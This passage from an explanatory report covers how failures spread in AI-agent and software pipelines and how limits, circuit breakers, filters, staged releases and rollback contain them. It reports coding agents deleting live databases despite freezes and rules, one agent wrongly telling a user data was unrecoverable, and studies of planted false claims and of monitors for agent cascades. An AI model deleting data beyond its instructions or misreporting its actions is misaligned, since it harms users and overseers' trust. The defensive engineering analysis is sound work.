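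Permissions can go out of date too. Between the handover and the purchase, the customer may cancel the job, or an employee may withdraw the purchasing agent's authority. A sub-agent that passed its only check at ten o'clock would still buy at noon. If the payment service checks again before each privileged action (one that needs special permission), the withdrawal takes effect for all 20 sub-agents at once. However, every purchase then takes slightly longer and depends on one more service.

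Some trading firms reach an exchange through another firm's trading code and then let their own clients do the same. The European Commission calls this sub-delegation. The firm providing access must be able to tell the separate order streams apart, even if it doesn't know who is behind them. All its clients' orders must pass through its controls, so a client can't get a larger allowance by adding clients of its own.

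### The confused deputy

A component can also use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Engineers call such a component a confused deputy. Norm Hardy, who introduced the term in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of a billing file in the same folder, and it overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

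The retailer's refund agent can fail in the same way. Suppose a customer writes a complaint that asks for refunds on three other people's orders, payable to her own card. If the intake agent copies the request into its record and the claims agent approves it, the payment service will pay her, because it checks only that the refund agent has permission to pay, which is always true. The customer then receives refunds she had no authority to request, even though no component has exceeded its own authority.

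A size cap would only make the theft smaller. To prevent it, the payment service has to check the rights of the person who made the request. The retailer could replace the refund agent's standing permission to pay with a separate permission for each approved claim, valid for one order and one card. A separate program would issue each permission after checking in the order database that the customer had bought the goods.

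In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed adapting this idea to AI agents by extending OAuth, a widely used system that lets people allow one application to act for them in another. The proposed credentials identify the user, the agent and the authority the user has delegated, so a service can check all three before it acts.

Some companies already offer part of this. Railway, which hosts other firms' software, has a connection designed for agents. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, describes this setup in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and concludes that an agent can't go rogue under it. That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing or follow instructions that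 an attacker has hidden in a document.

### Why the limit belongs outside the component

A limit can fail together with the component that contains it. If the refund agent keeps its own count of payments, a fault that makes it repeat payments may also reset the count. Knight Capital's old router code, for instance, kept trading because it no longer received the count that would have made it stop.

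An AI agent's written instructions are the weakest place to put a limit on it. They influence the model's next step, but nothing forces that step to comply. Reid and colleagues distinguish the model from the harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and can hold some of them for approval. A limit in the harness works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it can miss an action in an unfamiliar form, such as a general web request that deletes a database. The service that would carry out the deletion is a better place for the limit, because every request has to go through it.

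Stock markets have the most developed rules on this subject. By 2009 many American brokers let customers trade under the broker's identification code, and some of those orders went directly to the exchange without anyone checking them, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC cites a press report that naked access accounted for an estimated 38% of average daily trading volume in US shares. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but could be unaware of them. Some brokers relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place.

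The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) banned naked access in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), and the EU's regulation places the same requirement on firms that use trading algorithms.

| Kind of limit | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and actions | Blocks securities that a customer is barred from trading | Blocks instruments that a trader has no permission to trade |
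| Size per action | Bounds on each order's price and size | Bounds on each order's price, value and volume |
| Rate | Price and size bounds over a short period, and a check for duplicates | Maximum number of messages and of repeated executions |
| Cumulative total | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole | Risk limits, applied where appropriate to clients, traders, desks or the whole firm |

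The EU's limit on repeated executions also works as an intervention control. After an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Both sets of rules also determine who controls the limits. The American rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own credit threshold. A broker can hand over specific regulatory checks, such as the one for barred securities, but not the financial limits. The customer taking over a check must itself be a registered broker and know the final client better. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff have added that this customer must not be trading for its own account. The arrangement requires a written contract and a thorough review, and the first broker remains responsible. Brokers can use risk software from independent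 companies.

In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct access to a market must be the only party that can set or change the limits on their orders. It can use software from the exchange or another supplier, but it remains responsible for whether the controls work. Its checks must also be separate from any the client runs, so a fault in the client's software doesn't disable both.

These rules prevent customers from setting their own limits, but a firm that trades for itself sets the limits on its own algorithms, so the separation has to come from within the firm. The European Commission requires someone independent of the trader to monitor the algorithm in real time and have the authority to challenge the trader. In the United States, the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes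 that the SEC did not accept Knight's certificate, which confirmed only that the firm had "processes" in place.

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight failed, so such rules don't guarantee working limits. European supervisors have had doubts too. Deloitte reports that they jointly reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, following the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which a mistaken sale by Citigroup had set off. The review led to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The briefing aims to make national supervision more consistent, but it is not binding, as the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

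### Three coding agents with broad permissions

Three incidents with AI coding agents show how much damage one component can do without enforced limits. Each involved a single agent with broad permissions, so they don't show how errors spread along a chain.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. By his account, the agent deleted his live database after he had ordered a freeze on all changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development ones. An agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the live one, even if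 it misreads or ignores its instructions.

What happened at AWS in December 2025 is disputed. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that a system customers use was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that two recent outages were related to AI errors. In a passage quoted by The Stack, the employee called them "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

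Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. It says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In a narrower statement reported by The Decoder, Amazon said that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

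The two accounts are compatible where authority limits are concerned, because the role's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but a single incident can't show whether an engineer would have been equally likely to delete the environment. Amazon itself responded by restricting authority, requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers an agent's access.

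The third company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental businesses. Both it and its hosting supplier, Railway, published accounts of what happened in April 2026. The agent involved was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, claims that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using a token from an unrelated file, and within nine seconds it had deleted the live database.

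Crane says that both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules prohibited destructive steps. He calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". He also published what he describes as the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. This text is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it matches the process that led to the mistake.

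Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says that nothing warned him it could delete data. He claims that every Railway token gives complete access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and Crane needed one that worked on his live service. If the database was in the same project as that service, only a limit on the token's actions, such as allowing it to change web addresses and nothing else, would have blocked the deletion.

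The deletion caused less permanent harm than Crane feared when he wrote his post, because Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. At the time of the post, he had restored a three-month-old backup, and rental firms were facing customers whose bookings had disappeared. According to Abdelwahab, the backups seemed gone because the command hid them from the customer's view, and Railway keeps further copies elsewhere for disasters.

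Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made by a program that sent the command directly. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a database volume. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee confirms that deletions by direct command were immediate and permanent. It isn't clear whether an AI agent was involved in that case. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the 48-hour period now applies to direct commands too.

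Rate limits and spending caps would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent deleted the company's entire live database in a single action. Faster detection would not have prevented the deletion either, since it took only nine seconds, too little time for staff to react. With the 48-hour delay, staff can still recover the data if somebody notices in time that it is missing. PocketOS's customers would have noticed within a day, but a company might not notice the loss of an archive it opens once a year.

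### Widening authority step by step

Tight limits can remove the benefit of automation. If a person has to approve every refund, the retailer might as well let that person pay it. But many limits barely hinder the work, because they take away authority that the task never needed. An agent that manages web addresses works just as well with a token that can't delete databases. Undo periods also barely hinder the work, since the agent can keep deleting things without waiting for approval.

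If a limit slows down useful work, it can apply only to the few actions with the most at stake. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, and 10 are for more than $200. If only those 10 need approval, the agent still handles 99% of refunds alone, and a mistaken refund made without approval can cost at most $200.

Authority can also grow with experience. The European Commission requires firms, before they deploy a trading algorithm, to limit the number of instruments and markets it trades and the price, value and number of its orders. These limits should be cautious even if the algorithm has worked well in another market. A firm's general risk limits must also account for how long the firm has been trading with algorithms.

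A simple statistical rule indicates how quickly the retailer could raise a cap. If an agent completes n independent refunds without an error, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Suppose it wants the expected loss to stay below 50 cents per refund, even at that upper bound. The largest permitted refund, v, must then satisfy

v × 3/n ≤ $0.50.

| Refunds without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Largest permitted refund |
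|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $50 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | $200 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | $1,000 |

The rule works only if someone checks the refunds against evidence from outside the pipeline. Otherwise, the 300 kettle refunds would have counted as 300 successes and earned the refund agent a higher cap. The retailer also needs to test large refunds separately, because customers may word complaints about laptops differently from complaints about kettles, and fraudsters have more reason to seek large refunds. If the supplier changes the model, the count has to start again, because the old record came from a different model.

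The European rules show that regulators consider graduated authority practical in a fast, competitive market, but not how much loss it prevents or how much profitable trading it delays. A company could measure both effects for AI agents by giving similar agents different limits on the same kind of work, then comparing the costs of errors and delays.

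## How can a spreading failure be stopped automatically?

A cap limits the damage a fault can do, but the fault continues until a person or a program stops it. People are often too slow, as they were at Knight Capital and PocketOS.

### The circuit breaker

In software, a circuit breaker is a small program that sits between a component and a service it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* describes three states. A closed breaker lets requests through, as a closed electrical circuit lets current flow, and counts recent failures. If the failures exceed a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and immediately rejects every request, so the caller doesn't wait for an answer that won't come. When a timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial request through. DZone's *Introduction to the Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the breaker closes if the service answers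 this request and opens again if it doesn't.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent sends 10 requests a second to a payment service, and each request times out after 5 seconds. The agent's breaker checks the results from the last 10 seconds, opens when half are failures, and stays open for 30 seconds.

| Time | Event | Breaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Payment service stops answering | Closed |
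| 5 s | First requests time out | Closed |
| 7.5 s | 25 of the last 50 results are failures | Open |
| 37.5 s | Timer runs out, one trial request goes through | Half-open |
| 42.5 s | Trial request times out | Open |
| 60 s | Payment service recovers | Open |
| 72.5 s | Second trial request succeeds | Closed |

During the one-minute outage, the payment service receives 76 requests instead of 600. However, the breaker also blocks about 125 requests after the service has recovered.

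A shorter break reduces that loss. With a 5-second break, the default in Microsoft's .NET library, payments would resume at 62.5 seconds, after five failed trials instead of one. The extra trials are worthwhile for a single caller, but if 1,000 callers each send a trial every ten seconds, the struggling service has to handle 100 extra requests a second.

The breaker should count only failures within a recent window. A few requests always fail, so a running total would eventually open the breaker on a healthy service. If the rule uses the ratio of failures to requests, it also needs a minimum number of requests. Otherwise, if the refund agent sends only two requests in a night and one fails, the 50% failure rate could open the breaker. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* adds that administrators should be able to force a breaker open or closed.

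### Keeping an overload from spreading

A breaker opens only after requests have failed, and by then the caller may be overloaded too. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large services, gives the example of ten servers with 1,000 worker threads between them, each handling one request at a time. At 1,000 requests a second, each lasting a tenth of a second, only 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests, or 50 a second, stop completing because the data they need is unavailable. If each waits 100 seconds before giving up, these requests alone need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads. The servers have only 1,000, so they can handle only about 20% of all requests, although nothing was wrong with 95% of them.

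If requests timed out after one second, the stuck ones would occupy only 50 threads. Another remedy is to divide the threads into separate pools so that one caller can't use them all. Google suggests limiting any one client to 25% of the threads. If each of the retailer's four agents could use only a quarter of the order database's capacity, the refund agent's retries would exhaust only its own quarter, and the intake agent would keep answering customers. But a busy agent couldn't use capacity that the others leave idle.

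Long queues hide an overload without relieving it. In another of Google's examples, a request takes 0.1 seconds to process, but 1.1 seconds in total if it joins a full queue ten times as long as the number of threads. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than half the number of threads, so that the server rejects excess work early. Requests can also carry their deadlines. If a request starts with 30 seconds and the first component uses 7, the next has 23 left. A component that receives an expired request can drop it instead of working on an answer nobody is waiting for.

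Load shedding means rejecting some requests so that the rest succeed. In Google's *Handling Overload*, each request carries one of four importance labels, and an overloaded service rejects the least important first. The retailer could give refunds a high label and the stock agent's nightly count a low one, since the count can wait a few hours. Rejecting a request still takes the service some work, so Google's callers also drop some of their own requests before they reach the network. A caller starts doing this once it has made more than twice as many requests in two minutes as the service accepted.

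After servers begin to crash, traffic has to fall to a level the remaining healthy servers can handle. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to fail at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 would almost certainly not save it. If only a tenth of the servers are still healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover. Operators can then raise it slowly.

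Retries need their own limits. With exponential backoff, a caller waits longer before each attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. The waits should also vary at random. If 1,000 requests fail together and are all retried one second later, they arrive in a single burst. Random waits of up to ten seconds would spread them out to about 100 a second.

A retry budget limits the total number of retries. Google allows three attempts per request, but a caller can retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In a severe overload, three attempts per request would nearly triple the traffic without the budget, while the 10% limit holds it to about 1.1 times the normal level. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota. Each retry uses credits and successful requests restore them, so the credits run out during a long outage.

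Retry limits must also account for the layers in a chain of calls. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends zero or one retry for services low in the chain. At Google, only the layer directly above the failing service retries. When its retries fail, it returns an error marked "overloaded; don't retry". For the retailer's three layers with four attempts each, Google's rule would cut the database requests caused by one verdict from 64 to 4.

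Repeating a request must also be harmless. AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* advises making operations idempotent, which means that repeating them has the same effect as doing them once. A refund isn't naturally idempotent, because a repeated request pays the customer twice. The retailer can prevent this by giving each verdict a unique number and having the payment service ignore any request whose number it has already processed.

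Google and AWS base this advice on long experience with very large systems, not on controlled comparisons. For instance, the fall from triple to 1.1 times the traffic is a worst-case calculation. The advice is also hard to apply everywhere. AWS recommended limits on retries in 2022, but its own lease managers collapsed under repeated attempts in October 2025.

### When every request succeeds

None of these controls would have reacted to the kettle incident, because every request succeeded. A breaker that counts timeouts and error messages would have stayed closed. The breaker's state machine is still useful for error cascades, but it has to count something other than errors and timeouts.

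The alternative that takes the least effort is to check each message's form. A schema lists the fields a message must contain and the values each can take. Reid and colleagues rank schemas at every handover among the most effective ways to prevent cascades, because schemas limit which wrong outputs the next agent will accept. A schema could have rejected the blank fields in Google Cloud's policy record, and a range check could have rejected Citigroup's $444 billion basket. But all 300 kettle records pass both checks, because "defective" is a permitted category and £40 is a plausible refund.

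Comparing a component's output with its input catches more errors. Knight's router sent out far more shares than customers had ordered, and a simple count would have exposed the error. For the intake agent, comparing the customer's message with the complaint record would show that the customer wrote "late" but the agent recorded "defective". This second check needs a program that can interpret text, so it is slower and makes mistakes of its own.

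Refunds paid must equal refunds approved, and checking the two totals against each other would reveal double payments within minutes. This check would have missed the kettle failure because the payments matched their verdicts exactly. To catch it, the retailer would have had to count something outside the pipeline, such as returned goods. If customers must send defective goods back, 300 refunds with no returns would indicate a problem, but only after a week or two, when the goods should have arrived.

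A second language model can judge whether an output looks plausible and catch mistakes that no fixed rule describes, but it may share the first model's blind spots. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final result against the user's original task, not just each agent's part. At the retailer, this would mean checking whether a customer who complained about a late kettle received what the policy offers for late deliveries.

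The last option is to watch for drift from a baseline. If the kettle normally gets two defect claims a day and 300 arrive, a breaker can hold the payments without deciding whether any single record is wrong. It can't distinguish a misreading agent from a faulty batch of kettles, so a person still has to investigate. It also misses slow changes if the software keeps recalculating the baseline from recent data, because a gradually growing error becomes part of the baseline.

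### False alarms and missed errors

Setting any content check to miss fewer errors also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 complaint records a day and a second model checks them all. A sensitive setting catches 80% of wrong records but also flags 5% of correct ones. A cautious setting catches 50% and flags 1%. Each alarm costs £2 for a clerk to review, and each missed error costs £40.

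| Wrong records a day | Setting | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sensitive | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% | £1,950 |
| 100 | Cautious | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% | £2,298 |
| 10 | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% | £1,096 |
| 10 | Cautious | 5 | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | £410 |

The better setting depends on the base rate, the share of records that are wrong before the check. If one record in 100 is wrong, the sensitive setting is cheaper. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it costs more than twice as much as the cautious setting, because nearly all its alarms are false. A retailer that improves its intake agent lowers the base rate, so it should adjust the check too.

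A breaker can partly avoid this problem by counting alarms instead of reacting to each one. At about 400 correct records an hour, the sensitive setting produces 20 false alarms an hour on average, and chance alone will almost never push that number above 40. If the 300 kettle records are spread over ten hours and the check catches 80% of them, they add 24 alarms an hour. That brings the total to about 44, so a breaker set at 40 would probably open within the first hour or two.

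That calculation is weak because the 300 errors have one cause, so the check is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An average catch rate of 80% might mean that the check catches four kinds of mistake out of five and always misses the fifth. Counting alarms also won't stop a single large error, such as a £50,000 refund.

### A filter between agents

Xie and colleagues, whose contagion model describes how a false claim spreads through a group of agents, also built a defence against it. They placed a layer of software between the agents that intercepts every message but leaves the connections as they are. It works in four steps:

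1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It marks a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if neither applies.
3. The layer then deals with the yellow claims. In the "speed" setting, it passes them on with a warning. In the "balanced" setting, it verifies those from influential agents, such as supervisors, and in the "strict" setting it verifies them all. Verification uses a knowledge base and a language model.
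4. If any claim is red, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the contrary evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, a circuit breaker removes the claims that are still red and lets the rest through.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three agent frameworks by inserting false claims, some plain and some disguised as company policy or urgent security advice. Containment is the share of runs whose final result was free of the false claim. A usable result is both free of the false claim and complete enough to serve its purpose. Resource use is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

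| Defence | Containment | Usable results | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review by each agent | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, speed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, balanced | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 0.79 | 0.11 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 0.76 | 0.16 | 13,323 | 65 |

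The strict setting used 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review. Most of the benefit came from the setting that used the fewest tokens. Moving from balanced to strict nearly doubled token use but increased containment by only one percentage point.

Some results were well below the averages. On LangGraph, the speed setting contained only 58.3% of claims disguised as company policy. All three settings contained 76.7% of false security advice on the same framework, so verifying more claims did not help in this case. The average for self-review also combines high and low rates, since agents that reviewed their own work stopped 73% to 100% of plain claims but at most 19% of disguised ones.

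AGrail checks whole messages and replaces unsafe ones with a placeholder. The control-flow guard checks only which agent may hand work to which. Both prevented most infections, but only 11% of runs with AGrail and 16% with the control-flow guard produced a usable result. A guard can score well on containment alone by disrupting the work. The token figures also understate how many tokens these two guards used per usable result, because they cover only successful runs. If failed runs used about as many tokens, AGrail used roughly 180,000 per usable result, compared with 24,000 for the speed setting and 40,000 for self-review.

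Xie and colleagues also switched off parts of the layer to see which mattered. Without blocking, the layer still examined every claim, but containment was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Those runs used nearly five times as many tokens as undefended ones. The agents kept using claims that the layer had identified as false. A monitoring system that only writes warnings to a log could fail the same way if nothing downstream acts on them.

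Splitting messages into claims also seems to matter. Without it, containment averaged 40%, but results varied so much between runs that the figure is only a rough guide.

The experiment favoured the defence because Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base that the layer consulted, and the attackers did not adapt to the layer. A company would need its own trustworthy record of the facts. At the retailer, a claim that a kettle is defective contradicts nothing in the order database or the delivery log, since a kettle can be both late and broken. The layer would mark the claim yellow, and only the customer's original message could settle the matter. The component that compares claims also makes mistakes. On a set of claims labelled by people, it was right 71.2% of the time, and a larger version of the same model was right 82.7% of the time.

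### Detecting a cascade from its pattern

Another approach monitors how agents influence one another, without checking whether their claims are true. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) monitors four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and the way agents carry out their tasks. For each pair of agents, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict the other's next behaviour, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own history. These estimates form a table of influence that changes with every turn.

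The software uses the table to calculate the strength of the two main patterns of influence. A busy but healthy team has one dominant pattern. The software can raise an alarm only if total influence is growing while the weaker pattern gains on the stronger one. Venkatesh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents are reinforcing one another. The software also checks for a sudden change in the structure or a spread across several channels, to filter out short bursts of activity. It then raises the alarm at once if a strong enough route runs through the network. Otherwise, it waits to see whether the signs persist.

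The evaluation covered 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, mostly with GPT-5.4. At a setting that falsely flagged 5% of harmless runs, the method detected 79% of attacks overall, and 74% within five turns. In AutoGen teams it detected 87%, compared with 71% for a language model that read the entire transcript. Detection fell to 61% when the software could see only messages, which suggests that much of the evidence is in memory, tools and execution. The monitoring added less than 1% to running time.

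The method also identifies the agent where the trouble started, and was correct in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the test. An automatic control could use this to isolate one agent instead of stopping the whole group, but it would isolate the wrong agent about one time in five.

These results are promising for attacks but are weaker evidence about honest mistakes. In a fixed pipeline like the retailer's, the claims agent relies on the complaint record whether it is right or wrong, so the pattern of influence would probably look the same on the day of the kettle incident as on any other. Venkatesh and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test attackers who try to evade the monitor.

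The rarity of real cascades is a problem here too, because more than three quarters of the test scenarios were attacks. If a company has one cascade in every 1,000 runs, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for each cascade. Because some cascades would also be missed, only about one alarm in 64 would be real.

Five turns may also be too slow. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice in small teams that shared a conversation, and the notice reached every agent within about three steps. The two studies count steps differently, but a detector that needs several turns can at best limit the later damage in such a team. The detector only raises alarms, so it would have to be connected to a control that blocks messages or suspends agents.

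### Releasing changes in stages

A fault is easier to detect if it starts small. In a staged release, a change applies to a small share of the work first, and to the rest only if the results look right. The kettle incident began when an employee edited the intake agent's instructions. Suppose the retailer had first applied the edit to 5% of complaints, chosen at random. About 15 of the 300 kettle complaints would then have come under the new instructions, and the refunds would have cost about £600 instead of £12,000.

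The staged release also provides a comparison between the two versions. The new instructions would have recorded all 15 of 15 late kettles as defective, while the old instructions would have recorded none of 285. A program can detect that difference and restore the old instructions without determining which version is right.

Rare faults take longer to find. If a fault affects one complaint in 1,000 and the new version handles 500 complaints a day, the fault has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day. That chance reaches 95% after about 3,000 complaints, or six days. Some faults never appear in a small trial because they occur only under full load.

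### Going back to a good state

After a control stops the spread, the pipeline may still contain wrong records and half-finished work. Rollback returns it to an earlier state known to be good. Google advises engineers to look for recent changes during a cascade and consider reverting them, and to log changes so they are quick to find.

For long tasks, Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints, saved copies of the agents' state. A rollback loses all the work done since the checkpoint, so frequent checkpoints reduce the loss. The copies also have to be kept for longer than an error can go unnoticed. If the retailer saves its records every hour and keeps the copies for a day, it can undo a mistake that staff find the same afternoon. But the kettle error could run for weeks, and by then no clean copy would be left. Even if one were, restoring it would erase thousands of correct records. Correcting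 only the records that depend on the mistake would be better. The layer that Xie and colleagues built keeps a history of each claim, which shows where it came from and which later claims rely on it.

For AI agents, the saved state has to include memory and shared files. In AI Village, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that found the file after that treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Deleting the original message would have left the file and the agents' memories in place.

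Rollback works only on what the company controls. The retailer can restore a complaint record exactly, but it cannot reverse a payment that has arrived in a customer's account. For that it needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. For example, it can ask each of the 300 kettle customers to return the £35 they received beyond the value of the £5 voucher, £10,500 in all. If a third agree, it recovers £3,500. It can also place the cancelled supplier order again, perhaps at a higher price or with a later delivery date.

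Compensating actions usually have to run in reverse order through the pipeline. The retailer should stop the order for the substitute kettles before it reorders the original ones, or it may end up with both. Compensating actions can also fail, so the pipeline needs a record of which ones are complete. Agent systems often lack these controls. Xie and colleagues cite research on travel-planning agents in which a cancelled flight left other bookings in conflict, with no rollback and no check on the plan as a whole.

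Some actions have no useful compensation. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, an apology doesn't make the address private again. Data deleted without a copy can't be recovered. A firm can offset a completed trade with an opposite one, but only at the new market price, which is how Knight lost money.

A designer can therefore put the steps that are hardest to undo last, after every check. The retailer's stock agent could reserve the substitute kettles at night but keep the old order until a program has compared the day's defect claims with the customers' original messages.

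## Can stopping one component make the failure worse?

Stopping a component changes the pipeline for every other component that relies on it. It can spread harm in four ways:

| What a stop can do | Example at the imaginary retailer |
|---|---|
| Move load elsewhere | Staff switch off one of the refund agent's two copies, and the other can't handle all the verdicts |
| Leave work half done | The stock agent stops after cancelling the old kettle order but before buying a substitute |
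| Remove information | The claims agent stops, so the stock agent counts no defect claims that night and reorders a faulty product |
| Make others act early | Customers hear that refunds stop once the day's total reaches a cap, so they hurry to claim and the total reaches the cap sooner |

The AWS and Microsoft outages spread in the first way, when automation took servers out of service and left the rest with more work.

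### Cloudflare's untested kill switch

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, 17 days after its November failure. It began when engineers turned off an internal tool for testing firewall rules. They were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory to inspect it, and the engineers were gradually raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. The testing tool couldn't handle the larger size and they didn't need it, so they disabled its rules with a kill switch. The switch used a different system from the gradual increase, one that sends settings to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

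The tool depended on a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall evaluate a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped this rule. But a later line of code looked up the results of every "execute" rule, and the skipped rule had none. The lookup failed, and visitors got an error message instead of the website. The mistake had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare had used the switch in earlier incidents, but never on a rule of this type.

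The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. All of them used an older version of its software with a standard set of firewall rules. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later.

The switch's good record was weak evidence that it would work on this rule. A trial on one test server with the older software would probably have exposed the error.

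Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on his blog Surfing Complexity, still favours kill switches. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), he argues that systems always end up behaving unexpectedly, so operators need ways to change that behaviour while the system runs. The reversal also reached the whole network in about a minute, which helped to end this outage.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published two weeks later, concludes that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. Cloudflare plans to release settings in stages, as it already does with software, and to reverse them automatically if a stage goes badly. This would also slow down a kill switch, but a one-minute trial on a few servers is short compared with a 25-minute outage.

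### One flight plan, two shutdowns

On 28 August 2023, Britain's air traffic control provider, NATS, lost its main flight planning system and the backup within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. When the software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace, it chose the code DVL, for Deauville in France. In the airline's original plan, that code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it.

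The main system disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false data away from air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and disconnected too. It ran identical software on identical hardware, so it could protect NATS against a hardware failure but not against faulty software logic.

Staff then had to enter plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, but it grew less accurate as flights changed. NATS and Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, limited flights to 360 an hour, then 60 and finally 30. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel puts the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

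Restarting the system didn't help at first. The queue removed a plan only after the system had processed it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front. Each time engineers restored the connection, the queue sent the plan again and the system shut down. NATS contacted the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer estimates that within 30 minutes it found the solution, which was to move the faulty plan into a separate queue.

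NATS says the shutdown was the safest option because the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The manufacturer adds that later messages update earlier ones, so losing a plan could corrupt its updates. The panel still concluded that the system should have been able to set the faulty plan aside.

A combined rule would meet much of NATS's objection. Suppose the system sets aside up to five faulty plans an hour, along with any updates to them, and shuts down at the sixth. At 800 plans an hour, one arrives every 4.5 seconds, so if every plan were faulty, the system would shut down in less than half a minute, about as long as the real shutdown took. If only one were faulty, staff would have only that plan to enter by hand.

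### Fail open or fail closed?

When a check itself fails, a system can fail open, which lets actions through, or fail closed, which blocks them. Cloudflare's firewall and NATS's planning system both failed closed. The better choice depends on the share of actions that are harmful (q), the cost of letting a harmful one through (H) and the cost of blocking a harmless one (B). Failing open costs less if
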